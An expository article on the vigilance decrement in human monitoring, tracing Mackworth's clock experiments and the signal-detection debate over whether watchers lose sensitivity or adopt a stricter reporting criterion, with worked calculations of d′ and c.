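# The vigilance decrement: lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses of attention

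## The clock test and the two ways to miss a signal

The vigilance decrement is the fall in the share of signals that people detect as time on a monitoring task increases. It appears most clearly when a person watches a display on which nearly everything is routine and has to report a rare event that looks much like the rest. Radar operators, assembly-line inspectors, airport screeners and air traffic controllers do this kind of work, as do people who supervise automated machinery or AI systems. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), lists missed threats at security checks, railway and aviation accidents, and medical errors among the mistakes that researchers have linked to failures of attention.

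Researchers agree that detections often fall during a long watch, but since 1963 they have disagreed about why. Watchers may lose some of their ability to tell signals from non-signals. They may still be able to tell them apart but become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Or their attention may lapse briefly, so that they miss whatever happens on the display in those moments. An employer who wants fewer misses needs to know which explanation is right. Asking people to report more readily helps if they have been seeing signals and not reporting them, but people who can no longer see the difference will make many false reports for each extra detection.

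### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while observers watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. The observers had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard. But according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies Press volume *Workload Transition*, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, and submarines slipped past to attack Allied shipping. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth received the commission in 1943. Belton (1958), in *Individual Differences in Performance on an Auditory Vigilance Task*, traces research on vigilance back to the practical problem of how long a radar watch should last.

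Mackworth's clock test kept the monotony of radar watching and removed almost everything else. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second, like the second hand of a clock without a face. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and this double jump was the signal the person watching had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or roughly one movement in a hundred.

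The psychologist Donald Broadbent, who worked at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, gave a fuller account of the procedure a decade later in *Perception and Communication* (1958). He writes that the subject in the original studies sat alone, as a man on a real watch would, and pressed a key at each double jump. The standard session lasted two hours, or 7,200 jumps. A signal lasted less than a second and left no trace on the display, so a subject who missed one could not look back and check.

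The men did best in the first half hour and never got back to that level. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the fall in accuracy at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline over the rest of the two hours. Belton also finds the largest drop between the first and second half hours. Shalev calls the early decline drastic, which is a strong word for a loss of that size but fits better if a missed signal could mean a missed submarine. The men were also trained, and any of them could do the task almost perfectly for a minute or two.

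Other laboratories found curves of a similar shape but with different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, redraws a 1963 graph of three such curves, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour in which observers knew where on the display a signal would appear. In one, detections fall from about 85% to about 75%. The other two begin near 70% and end slightly above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after 120.

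Half-hour averages probably hide the steepest part of the fall. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, made this complaint after trying to plot the results of 37 studies on common axes. Most of the loss occurs within the first 30 minutes, so a single figure for that period averages the good beginning with much of the decline. Experimenters often had little choice because signals were so rare. With a dozen signals in a period, one extra miss lowers a person's score by eight percentage points. Teichner's harsher criticism was that few experimenters had measured how well their subjects could detect the signal before the watch began. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of a poor score the watch itself caused. For static signals, such as a spot of light, Teichner found that the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals like the clock's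 produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

Mackworth also found the decline with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which the signal was an occasional tone slightly longer than the others. After the RAF learned of the results, a check of its submarine detection records, sorted by how long the operator had been on watch, suggested a similar rapid drop. Broadbent, who reports the check, gives no figures, but it still made the decline harder to dismiss as a product of dull laboratory conditions.

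But the decline was far from universal. On the simulated radar, it was small for a bright echo and sharp for a dim one. People who made few mistakes at the start of the clock test declined little, while those who began badly got worse. In one of Broadbent's own tests, watchers monitored twenty dials, and a dangerous reading stayed on display until someone acted on it. Their responses were no slower at the end than at the beginning.

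### What brought detections back

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline, and theorists have drawn on his successes and failures ever since. Rest worked when two men alternated every half hour. Each returned to the clock at full efficiency, so whatever causes the decline must wear off quickly.

In another version of the test, the subject had a telephone beside him during the two-hour watch, and after an hour the experimenter called and asked him to do even better for the rest of the test. Detections returned to their starting level, then fell again over the next half hour. Shalev adds, however, that having to wait for the call lowered performance overall, presumably because listening for a telephone is itself a small monitoring task.

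Feedback helped more than the call. When the man heard over a loudspeaker after each signal whether he had caught or missed it, he kept up his performance for the full two hours. Feedback had the same effect in the listening task. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, also kept detections level, but inert tablets made no difference.

Urging subjects in advance did not help. Mackworth gave some subjects a second display, on which a marker representing an aircraft moved across a map, and told them to be especially vigilant when it entered a danger zone. According to Shalev, the briefing also led them to expect more signals at that point. The marker reached the zone after an hour, and detections did not improve. The telephone message was also an exhortation, so this failure does not show that exhortation is useless. The call came from another person in the middle of the decline and broke the monotony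 with a ringing bell, whereas subjects had to remember the danger-zone instruction and apply it without help an hour later. *The vigilance decrement* classes the call as an interruption, alongside the rest break, while Shalev treats it as a motivating message. Mackworth's design cannot separate the two readings, because nobody received a call without encouragement.

Later experiments with the clock and similar tasks extended the list. In 1950 Fraser failed to find the usual decline and suspected that his own presence in the room had prevented it. A direct comparison confirmed that people did much better with the experimenter there. Fraser's task was to spot an occasional circle of unusual size in a series projected on a screen. Detections declined over the watch when each circle stayed in view for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two. Broadbent thought this finding very important,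 because a brief lapse of attention would make a watcher miss short signals but not long ones. He also reported contrary evidence from Adams, who varied the duration and brightness of signals and found no reliable effect on the decline, perhaps because he compared different groups of people, who vary a great deal in how much they decline.

Performance declined even when people were kept busy. In one 1956 experiment, subjects pressed one key for every ordinary jump and another for every double jump, so they responded once a second for the whole session.

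Mackworth explained all this by analogy with Pavlov's dogs. A dog that has learned to salivate at a flash of light will stop if the flashes continue without food, which psychologists call extinction. A man alone with the clock also responds to signals and gets nothing for it. On this view, feedback takes the place of the food, and the telephone call resembles the sudden noise that briefly revives a fading reflex. Broadbent accepted the parallel but objected that if each unrewarded response weakens the habit, more frequent signals should make the decline faster, and some experiments had found the opposite. A defender could reply that the response to the ordinary jumps fades, and that this spreads to the double jumps because they look alike. That reply saves the theory but makes it hard to test.

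Several rival theories could also be stretched to fit the same facts. In 1972 Teichner remarked that investigators had applied most of the major concepts of experimental psychology to the decrement, and that the success of all of them showed how little anyone understood about what happens during a watch. Part of the trouble was that nearly all of these experiments measured only the percentage of signals reported, which many different theories could explain.

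### Why nobody counted the false reports

A watcher can make two kinds of mistake, missing a double jump or pressing the key at an ordinary one. Early vigilance researchers paid little attention to mistaken presses. At a symposium in 1961, Broadbent explained that he had neglected them because he assumed they were guesses and that a simple correction could remove their influence.

The correction assumes that a watcher either sees a signal or does not, and that someone who has seen nothing sometimes presses the key anyway. The share of non-signals that draw a press, F, then gives the rate of guessing. Some of the reported signals will also be lucky guesses, so if H is the share of signals reported, the share that the watcher really saw is (H − F)/(1 − F). If the watcher reports 80% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of non-signals, this comes to 78.9%.

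This correction is so small that it is easy to leave out. But if false reports are guesses, a watcher who becomes cautious and stops guessing altogether lowers their detection rate only from 80% to 78.9%, so caution could not explain a fall of ten points or more. Anyone who accepted the correction therefore had good reason to treat a falling detection rate as a loss of the ability to see signals.

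Broadbent had stopped believing in the guessing model. He and Margaret Gregory had asked watchers to rate their confidence in each report, and the ratings did not fit the model. Confidence ratings can test it because researchers can count less and less certain reports as detections and see how hits and false reports increase. If the extra reports are all guesses, the two should rise together along a straight line, but if they rest on partial evidence, the line bends, because reports made with moderate confidence are still right more often than chance. Broadbent argued instead for signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets had put forward in 1954.

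### Two curves and a cutoff

Signal detection theory assumes that perception is noisy. The pointer's ordinary jumps are all the same length, but they don't all look the same to the watcher, because the eye moves, the light flickers, or the previous jump has left a slightly wrong impression of what is normal. Each jump therefore gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it was a double one, and for ordinary jumps that amount varies around a low average. On a graph with evidence along the bottom and frequency up the side, the ordinary jumps form a bell-shaped curve.

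The double jumps form a second bell curve further to the right, because on average they look longer. If the two curves did not overlap, the watcher could always tell the two kinds of jump apart. In a difficult task they do overlap, because an ordinary jump sometimes looks long and a double jump sometimes looks short. Within the overlap, the watcher cannot know which has occurred.

The watcher can set a cutoff and report every jump whose evidence exceeds it. *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a primer by psychologists in Santa Barbara, describes the four possible outcomes. A signal above the cutoff is a hit, and a signal below it is a miss. A non-signal above the cutoff is a false alarm, and a non-signal below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals reported, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals reported as signals. These two rates are enough to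 describe performance, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

Sensitivity and the criterion can both differ between watchers, or within one watcher over time. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the curves. It measures how well the watcher can tell signals from non-signals, regardless of how willing they are to report a signal. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate instead.) The criterion is the position of the cutoff, or how much evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal. A strict or conservative criterion lies far to the right and a lenient one to the left.

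Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to work out both quantities if the curves are normal distributions of equal width. Measure everything in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Place the center of the non-signal curve at 0, the center of the signal curve at d′, and the cutoff at some point k. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its center, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The false-alarm rate is the part of the non-signal curve that lies beyond k, which means that z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the signal curve that lies beyond k, which means that z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves the sensitivity:

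d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The usual measure of the criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the point midway between the two curves. That is k − d′/2, which in terms of the observed rates becomes:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A watcher with c = 0 misses signals exactly as often as they raise false alarms on non-signals, in proportion. A positive c means that the watcher leans towards saying nothing. Many vigilance papers report another measure of the criterion, β, which is the height of the signal curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the non-signal curve there. If β is 3, evidence that only just reaches the cutoff is three times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, before allowing for how rare signals are. The formula for the normal curve gives a simple link between the measures:

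ln β = c·d′

Broadbent explained the basic picture on a blackboard at the 1961 symposium. Another participant had found that people made more hits and fewer false alarms from one day to the next as they practised, and he supposed that Broadbent would call this a more stringent criterion. Broadbent disagreed, because moving the cutoff always pushes hits and false alarms in the same direction. If hits went up while false alarms went down, the curves must have moved apart, so practice had improved people's sensitivity.

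### One fall in hits, two explanations

Suppose a watcher begins with 80% hits and 5% false alarms. Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.64, which is 2.49 when calculated from unrounded z-scores, and c = −(0.84 − 1.64)/2 = 0.40. An hour later, the hit rate has fallen to 65% (z = 0.39).

If only the criterion has moved, d′ is still 2.49, so the new false-alarm rate must satisfy z(F) = 0.39 − 2.49 = −2.10, which gives about 1.8%. In that case, the watcher discriminates as well as before but has become more cautious, with c up from 0.40 to 0.86.

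If instead d′ has fallen and c is still 0.40, the two z values still add up to −0.80. That gives z(F) = −0.80 − 0.39 = −1.19, or a false-alarm rate of about 12%. Sensitivity has dropped from 2.49 to 1.57.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Later, only the criterion has changed | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.86 | 8.4 |
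| Later, only d′ has changed | 65% | 12% | 1.57 | 0.40 | 1.9 |

An experimenter who recorded only hits would see the same 15-point decline in both cases. Over a thousand ordinary jumps, which take about 17 minutes on the clock, a watcher who raised 50 false alarms at the start would now raise 18 if he had become more cautious and nearly 120 if he had lost sensitivity. Either way, he would detect six or seven of the ten or so double jumps in that period. The example also shows what was wrong with the guessing correction, since under signal detection theory caution alone can lower the hit rate by 15 points while the false-alarm rate falls by only about three.

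The 12% figure takes "only d′ has changed" to mean that c stays fixed, and c measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the curves. When the signal curve moves towards the non-signal curve, the midpoint moves too, so a watcher with a constant c has lowered the cutoff from 1.64 to 1.19 standard deviations above the average ordinary jump. If the watcher had left the cutoff where it was while double jumps came to look less distinctive, false alarms would have stayed at 5%. Holding β constant gives about 7%. If perception as a whole had become noisier, spreading out both curves around an unmoved cutoff, false alarms would have reached about 23%. *Beyond detection rate* gives the rule that lost sensitivity raises false alarms and a stricter criterion lowers them, but lost sensitivity may also leave them level. The part of the rule about a stricter criterion is more useful in practice, because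 none of these forms of lost sensitivity produces a clear fall in false alarms.

Real watchers may not follow either pure pattern. If hits fall to 65% and false alarms stay at 5%, the formulas give a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 0.63, so both measures have changed. Whether such a watcher has become more cautious is partly a matter of definition, because the same numbers describe someone who kept the same cutoff but found the signals harder to see.

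Teichner thought that vigilance researchers should not use signal detection theory. He argued that it assumes people set their cutoff from exact knowledge of how often signals occur, which subjects cannot have after a few minutes of practice, usually with far more frequent signals than in the test. This objection weakens claims about where a watcher ought to put the cutoff more than it weakens the use of d′ and c as descriptions. The formulas use only the two observed rates and the assumed shape of the curves, so they work equally well when the cutoff is badly placed. Teichner also worried that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms, which makes both measures unreliable, and that problem is harder to answer. Lapses of attention add another complication, because they reduce both correct detections and false alarms.

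Mackworth's remedies can be explained in the same two ways as the decline. The telephone call brought detections back up. If it did so by making the men readier to press the key, they should also have begun to report more of the ordinary jumps, but not if it sharpened their discrimination. The loudspeaker gives more reason to suspect a change in readiness. As Broadbent describes it, the message came after signals, to confirm a detection or point out a miss, so a man who pressed the key at an ordinary jump would have heard nothing. Being told about every miss but never about a false alarm could have kept detections high for two hours simply by making the men uncomfortable about not pressing.

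## The case that watchers lose the ability to tell signals from non-signals

Some psychologists believe that watchers lose sensitivity, so that a faint echo is harder to tell from the background late in a watch than at the start, even for someone who is trying. Few of them deny that watchers also become more cautious. They argue that caution explains only part of the decline, and that the rest appears mainly in tasks where items arrive quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard.

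### The continuous clock

The first evidence came in 1963, when Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor used a version of the clock test in which the hand moved continuously. The signal was a brief pause that could come at any moment, so watchers could never safely look away. *The vigilance decrement* gives the range of d′ in these experiments as 3.0 (fairly easy) to 1.0 (very hard), and d′ fell during the watch whatever the difficulty.

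Performance also fell under forced choice, where people have to say which of several alternatives contained the signal and cannot answer "none". Reluctance to report does not lower scores in this procedure, so a stricter criterion is a poor explanation of the result. Inattention could still explain it, because someone who was looking elsewhere during the pause has to guess.

Measuring d′ on this clock was awkward because the calculation needs a false-alarm rate, and a hand that sweeps steadily around a dial produces no separate non-signals to count. Mackworth and Taylor therefore divided the dial into five-second intervals with white marks. They told watchers that each interval would contain at most one pause and asked them to respond only when the hand reached the next mark. Each interval without a pause then counted as one non-signal. But a pause lasted only about a fifth of a second, and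 watchers might in effect have judged each fifth of a second separately. If so, the experimenters had counted too few non-signals, and their false-alarm rates were about 25 times too high.

In *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965), Jane Mackworth checked whether this problem could have produced the decline. Housewives watched the clock on television monitors for an hour, seven at a time in separate booths. They could respond whenever they liked, and Mackworth encouraged them to respond if in doubt. She compared two such groups with two others that had followed the five-second rule, and calculated d′ under both assumptions about how often people make a decision. The choice of assumption changed the level of d′ considerably but had little effect on its decline. In one free-response group, d′ fell by 0.4 over the hour under both assumptions. In the other, it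 fell by 0.65 with the short decision interval and 0.86 with the long one.

The raw percentages from that last group are persuasive on their own. Hits fell from 76% in the first ten minutes to 58% in the last, while the false-alarm rate, calculated with the short interval, rose from 0.3% to 0.5%. False reports therefore increased from roughly one a minute to one and a half. Growing caution should have made them rarer.

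In one of the groups that followed the five-second rule, the hit rate fell from 70% in the first ten minutes to 44% in the last ten, while the false-alarm rate was 1.4% in both periods. If only the criterion had moved, the false-alarm rate would have dropped to about 0.2%. But each period contained only about 90 intervals without a signal, so the average watcher raised little more than one false alarm per period. Later critics have argued that scarce false alarms can make a change of criterion look like a loss of sensitivity.

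Broadbent and Gregory, working with other displays, found no fall in d′. Mackworth looked for the reason in differences between the tasks. In one experiment the signal was an occasional brighter flash, and d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In another, published in 1968, she compared the continuous clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping clock, and d′ fell only with the continuous one.

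This result makes it harder to explain the decrement in the original clock test by lost sensitivity. Norman Mackworth demonstrated the decrement on the jumping clock, yet people seem to have discriminated its signals as well at the end as at the beginning. The comparison also meant that the early evidence for lost sensitivity depended heavily on one piece of apparatus, the continuous clock. In a 1970 review, the psychologists Swets and Kristofferson listed five further studies in which d′ fell on that clock, all of them by Mackworth or Taylor. They also listed more than ten studies, mostly with other tasks, in which d′ had not fallen. They recommended finding out which kinds of display reduce sensitivity over time.

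### Fast events and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman's 1976 doctoral thesis at Aston University, *Task classification and decision processes in monitoring behaviour*, classified monitoring tasks along four dimensions: the sense involved, the number of sources to watch, the event rate, and the kind of comparison needed to recognize a signal. The event rate is the number of items that appear per minute, counting both signals and non-signals.

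The kind of comparison turned out to be the most important of these. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare each item with a remembered standard. The jumping clock is an example, because the watcher must remember how far an ordinary jump goes to recognize a double one. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is on display, as when the watcher has to detect that one of two lights shown together is brighter. Parasuraman called the two kinds "speed" and "closure" tasks, borrowing the names from a classification of perceptual abilities, but the plainer terms have replaced them.

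Parasuraman and his supervisor, Roy Davies, then sorted the published experiments into this taxonomy and presented the result at a conference on vigilance in Italy in 1976. Sensitivity had fallen reliably only in tasks that were both successive and fast. This held whether people looked or listened, and whether they watched one source or several. Swets, who was also there and had been sceptical of sensitivity losses, acknowledged the pattern in a footnote to his paper and put the dividing line between slow and fast tasks at 24 items a minute.

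The taxonomy explains much of the early disagreement. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory asked people to detect a slightly brighter flash, which is a successive task, but the flashes came every 3.5 seconds, a slow rate under the taxonomy. The continuous clock has no separate events, but it resembles a very fast successive task because the watcher must continuously compare the hand's movement with its usual speed.

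The jumping clock fits less well. It moves once a second and requires a remembered standard, so it belongs with the fast successive tasks, but Jane Mackworth found no loss of sensitivity on it. This does not contradict Parasuraman, who held that only such tasks produce losses, not that all of them do. However, a classification with exceptions like this is of limited use for predicting whether a particular monitoring job will make watchers less able to tell signals from non-signals.

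The studies that Parasuraman and Davies compared also differed in many other ways, including their signals, session lengths and instructions, and those differences might have produced the pattern. To show that speed and memory were responsible, researchers had to vary both in one experiment and hold the rest constant.

### Parasuraman's tones and lights

Parasuraman did this with sounds in 1979. Four groups each listened for 45 minutes, which he divided into three 15-minute blocks. Two groups had the simultaneous task, in which every item was a short burst of noise and the signal was a 1,000-hertz tone inside the burst. The other two had the successive task, in which every item was a 1,000-hertz tone and the signal was a slightly louder one. For each task, one group heard 15 items a minute and the other 30.

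He presented about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, so that about one item in fifteen was a signal in every group. If the number of signals per minute had stayed the same, signals would have made up a smaller proportion of the items at the faster rate, and that alone might have made people more reluctant to report them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites two other experiments, both from 1968, that also kept the proportion of signals constant and still found worse performance at faster rates.

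People rated how confident they were that each item was a signal, on a four-category scale. These ratings give a better estimate of sensitivity than yes-or-no answers because hits can be plotted against false alarms at several cutoffs, from strict to lenient. The resulting line is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the more it bows away from the diagonal, the better the person discriminates. The lenient cutoffs also yield more false alarms, so the estimate depends less on a few errors.

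Hits and false alarms both declined over the three blocks in all four groups, so listeners had adopted a stricter criterion whatever the task or the speed. But d′ fell only in the group that did the successive task at 30 items a minute. In that group, the stricter criterion accounted for part of the missed signals and poorer discrimination for the rest.

The slow groups heard about 15 signals per block and the fast groups about 30. Estimates of d′ are noisier with fewer signals, so a modest loss of sensitivity in the slow successive group could have gone undetected. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two fast groups, which heard the same number of signals and differed only in the kind of task.

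The two groups also differed in that only the simultaneous task required people to pick a tone out of noise. Parasuraman ran a second experiment to separate this difference from the need for memory, using two circular lights that flashed together. In the successive task, both lights dimmed slightly, which watchers could notice only by remembering their usual brightness. In one simultaneous task, a single light dimmed, so watchers could compare it with the other. In a second simultaneous task, a small circle appeared in the center of one light. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the successive one. The successive task and the first simultaneous task are an especially close match because the signal in both was a dimming of the same lights.

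These results are hard to explain with theories that give the decline a single cause. Someone who looks away from the display, or stops listening, should miss both kinds of signal. Parasuraman had already used the pattern in his thesis to reject two such theories. One held that people make fewer "observing responses" over time, meaning that they direct their eyes and attention at the display less often. The other attributed the decline to a weakening connection between the watcher's senses and the source of the signals. Neither gives an obvious reason why the loss of sensitivity should depend on whether the standard is on display or in memory. Both would need the added assumption that people look away more often when they have something to remember.

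### Blurred digits

The next important experiment showed that sensitivity can fall quickly. Many psychologists had come to use a shorter test of sustained attention, the continuous performance test, which shows one letter per second for about ten minutes. A fifth or more of the letters are signals. Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007), in *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics*, note that people with brain damage do worse on this test than others, but that studies using it often ignored whether performance declined over time.

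In 1983, Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang introduced an eight-minute task in which every item was a blurred digit and the signal was a zero. Detection began to decline within five minutes. This suggested that a sufficiently demanding display could produce in minutes the decline that observers in Norman Mackworth's classic experiments had shown over half an hour.

The experiment's result is also hard to fit into the taxonomy. A person can recognize a zero without comparing it with the digit before, so the task does not seem successive in the way that listening for a louder tone does. If having to remember what a blurred zero looks like made the task successive, almost every task would count as successive and the distinction would no longer be useful. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, published a decade later, gave a broader rule that attributed true losses of sensitivity to extremely demanding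 tasks with signals that are hard to discriminate. It listed poor image quality, speed and memory load as sources of that difficulty.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

By the mid-1990s there were enough experiments to test the taxonomy statistically. See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) collected 42 studies published in English between 1980 and 1992 that had tested adults and reported a measure of sensitivity. The studies contained 138 separate conditions. For each, where the data allowed, they took the sensitivity score from the first period of the watch, subtracted the score from the last period, and divided the difference by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time:

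effect size = (first sensitivity − last sensitivity) / √(mean square error for time)

A positive number means that sensitivity fell, as it did in the great majority of conditions. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55. A few very large effects, including one near 5, raised the average, so the median is a better guide to the typical experiment.

These figures are easy to misread because most effect sizes in psychology divide a difference by the ordinary spread of scores between people. The formula used here divides it by an error term, which is smaller when the same people are tested in every period because it leaves out the stable differences between them. If people's scores in different periods correlate at 0.75, for example, the formula gives a number twice as large as the usual one. The median of 0.55 shows that losses were fairly consistent from person to person within an experiment,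 but it doesn't measure how much discrimination anyone lost.

In 1977, Swets gave a rough estimate of about 20% for the statistically significant losses of d′. If a watcher starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, a loss of that size would reduce hits to about 64%, assuming the cutoff stays the same distance above the average non-signal.

See and colleagues concluded that losses of sensitivity were "much more prevalent than previously believed" and occurred in many situations besides fast successive tasks. They also added a fifth dimension to the taxonomy, the kind of stimulus. Sensory tasks define the signal by a physical change, such as a brighter light or a louder tone, while cognitive tasks use symbols such as letters or digits. In a regression across the conditions, event rate, the kind of comparison and the kind of stimulus all mattered, and the effect of each depended on the other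 two.

| Comparison | Stimuli | Predicted loss of sensitivity as events go from 5 to 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | Sensory | Rises from near zero to about 1.0 |
| Simultaneous | Symbolic | Rises from near zero to about 0.5 |
| Simultaneous | Sensory | Falls modestly |
| Successive | Symbolic | Falls modestly |

The meta-analysis strongly supports the first row, which is the taxonomy's central claim. Parasuraman's tones and lights were sensory stimuli, and fast successive tasks with such stimuli again produced the largest losses. The second row widens the taxonomy by showing that sensitivity also falls as the pace increases when the watcher has no standard to remember from one item to the next.

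The last two rows contradict the taxonomy. If memory load and speed together reduce discrimination, the loss in a successive task with digits should grow as the digits come faster, but the regression shows a slight trend the other way. For simultaneous sensory tasks, the regression also predicts a somewhat larger loss at slow rates, where there should be none under the taxonomy.

There are two reasons to be cautious about both the support and the contradiction. The 138 conditions came from only 42 studies, so many shared a laboratory, a procedure and sometimes the same people. No experimenter assigned event rates across the whole collection, so the slow tasks may have differed from the fast ones in ways the regression could not adjust for.

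The distinction between sensory and symbolic tasks is especially doubtful. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, point out that some symbolic tasks are unsuitable for signal detection analysis. If the signal is a pair of digits that differ by no more than one, and the digits are easy to read, then each pair clearly is or isn't a signal. People who get it wrong have probably guessed or pressed the wrong key, but a rise in such errors will lower the calculated d′ and so look like a loss of sensitivity.

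Other tasks with letters or digits may also be sensory. Gyles and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which people had to identify single digits through visual noise, and how well they could see may have limited their performance. For the same reason, they count the blurred zeros of Nuechterlein and colleagues as a sensory task, whereas *The vigilance decrement* uses that experiment to illustrate a cognitive one. Because specialists disagree about how to classify a well-known task, the table rows that depend on the distinction between sensory and cognitive tasks deserve less confidence than the row for successive sensory tasks, which Parasuraman's experiments also support.

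More recent experiments have not settled how widespread the loss is. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, found that both sensitivity (d′) and willingness to report fell when 56 people judged durations at a fast pace. The following year, the same laboratory reported that in another task the criterion changed but sensitivity did not fall.

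### Resource depletion

The usual explanation for lost sensitivity is resource depletion theory, which treats attention as a limited supply of processing capacity that people can direct to whatever they are doing. Judi See, lead author of the meta-analysis, argues in *Vigilance* (2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, that the decline occurs because a demanding watch uses up capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Other supporters write of "reservoirs of energy". As the supply falls, the watcher has less capacity for each item and processes it less accurately. The internal impressions of signals and non-signals become noisier, the two curves overlap more, and d′ falls.

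The theory can explain why memory and speed matter. In a successive task, the watcher has to keep the standard in working memory, the short-term store people use to hold a telephone number while dialing it, even when nothing is happening on the display. A fast task requires more comparisons each minute and leaves less time to recover between them. The theory can also explain why some tasks show no loss. Capacity runs down only if it is used faster than it recovers. A slow successive task or a fast simultaneous one may not use it that fast, but a task that is both fast and successive does.

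A 1987 experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues fits this prediction. People watched pairs of bars on a screen at 6, 12, 24 or 48 pairs a minute. The signal was a taller bar on one side in the simultaneous task and two taller bars in the successive task. Detections in the simultaneous task held steady until the rate reached 48 a minute, but in the successive task they had already dropped at 24. See considers this strong support for resource theory. But the result is based on the share of signals detected at each rate, which could also fall because people adopted a stricter criterion or because comparing with memory is harder when there is less time.

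Better evidence would show that the effects of hard work carry over into later work. In a 1993 study by Gluckman and colleagues, some people monitored two tasks at once and then switched to one. Just after the switch they did worse than people who had monitored a single task throughout, but they caught up by the end of the session. One would expect this if monitoring two tasks had used up something that took time to recover.

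Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl had earlier found the opposite. They changed the event rate halfway through a 40-minute watch, and people who switched from a slow rate to a fast one detected fewer signals than those who had worked at the fast rate throughout. According to the depletion theory, an easy first half should have left them with more capacity. The experimenters suggested that the fast rate felt more demanding by contrast, which may be true but doesn't involve a store of capacity.

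Tests of complexity have been just as mixed. In 1963 Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and detections declined from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In 1984 Warm and colleagues found that detections of digit pairs fell over time when the rule for a signal was simple and rose when it was more complicated. If demanding work drains capacity, the opposite should happen, unless the harder rule helps in some other way, such as by keeping people interested. See accepts that nobody can predict whether added complexity will lessen or worsen the decline.

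Supporters have also looked for evidence of resource depletion in the brain. In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, a defense of the sensitivity account from the University of Central Florida, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues cite studies in which the speed of blood flow to the brain falls during a watch, and falls further in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. They interpret the slowing as a sign that metabolic resources are running low. The difference between tasks fits the taxonomy strikingly well, and the measurements partly answer the complaint that a resource can be observed only through the performance it is supposed to explain. But a brain doing less work also needs less blood, so the same slowing would occur if people were gradually putting less effort into a tiring task. Blood flow alone therefore cannot show that a resource had run out.

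The sensitivity account could be right even if watchers do not deplete their mental resources. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* describes the difference between successive and simultaneous tasks as one of the main findings in favor of resource theory, but Parasuraman's thesis originally attributed the losses to limits on the data in memory. A task is data-limited when the quality of the information limits performance, so that applying more capacity would not help. A listener who has heard hundreds of nearly identical tones may no longer remember accurately how loud the ordinary ones are, however much capacity they have left. Their discrimination would get worse in a successive task but not in a simultaneous one, where the standard is presented each time.

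## The case that watchers become more reluctant to report

Hits and false alarms fell together in all four of Parasuraman's listening groups, including the three whose d′ held steady. Psychologists who explain the decrement by a stricter criterion start from results like this. In their view, a radar operator late in a watch may see a faint echo as well as ever but want more evidence before reporting it. They can accept that discrimination also suffers in some demanding tasks, because they mainly claim that growing caution appears in almost every task and often explains the whole fall in detections. Some add that the caution is sensible, since watchers are learning how rare signals are.

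### Brighter flashes and larger disks

Evidence about false reports led Broadbent to this view. The psychologist W. P. Colquhoun had noticed that false reports rose and fell with detections in some studies, and the Royal Navy had obtained similar results. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent told the 1961 symposium that he strongly suspected changes of criterion explained the decline during a watch, the recovery after a rest and the benefit of alerting people.

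In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published experiments on how noise and time on watch affected the detection of sounds and lights. They concluded that people adopted a stricter criterion over time, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. But the hit rate did not decline. A stricter criterion with a constant d′ must lower the hit rate, so the change in criterion was probably either too small to show or hidden by chance variation. Without a decline in hits, the study showed little about what causes the decrement.

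Their 1965 experiments, in which people watched for brighter flashes, were more informative. In some experiments about one flash in five was a signal (3.5 a minute), and in others as few as one in seventeen (one a minute). After every flash, watchers said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure, which let Broadbent and Gregory estimate d′ from several cutoffs, as in Parasuraman's later experiment with tones. They found "no indication whatever" of a fall in d′ when people watched in quiet conditions.

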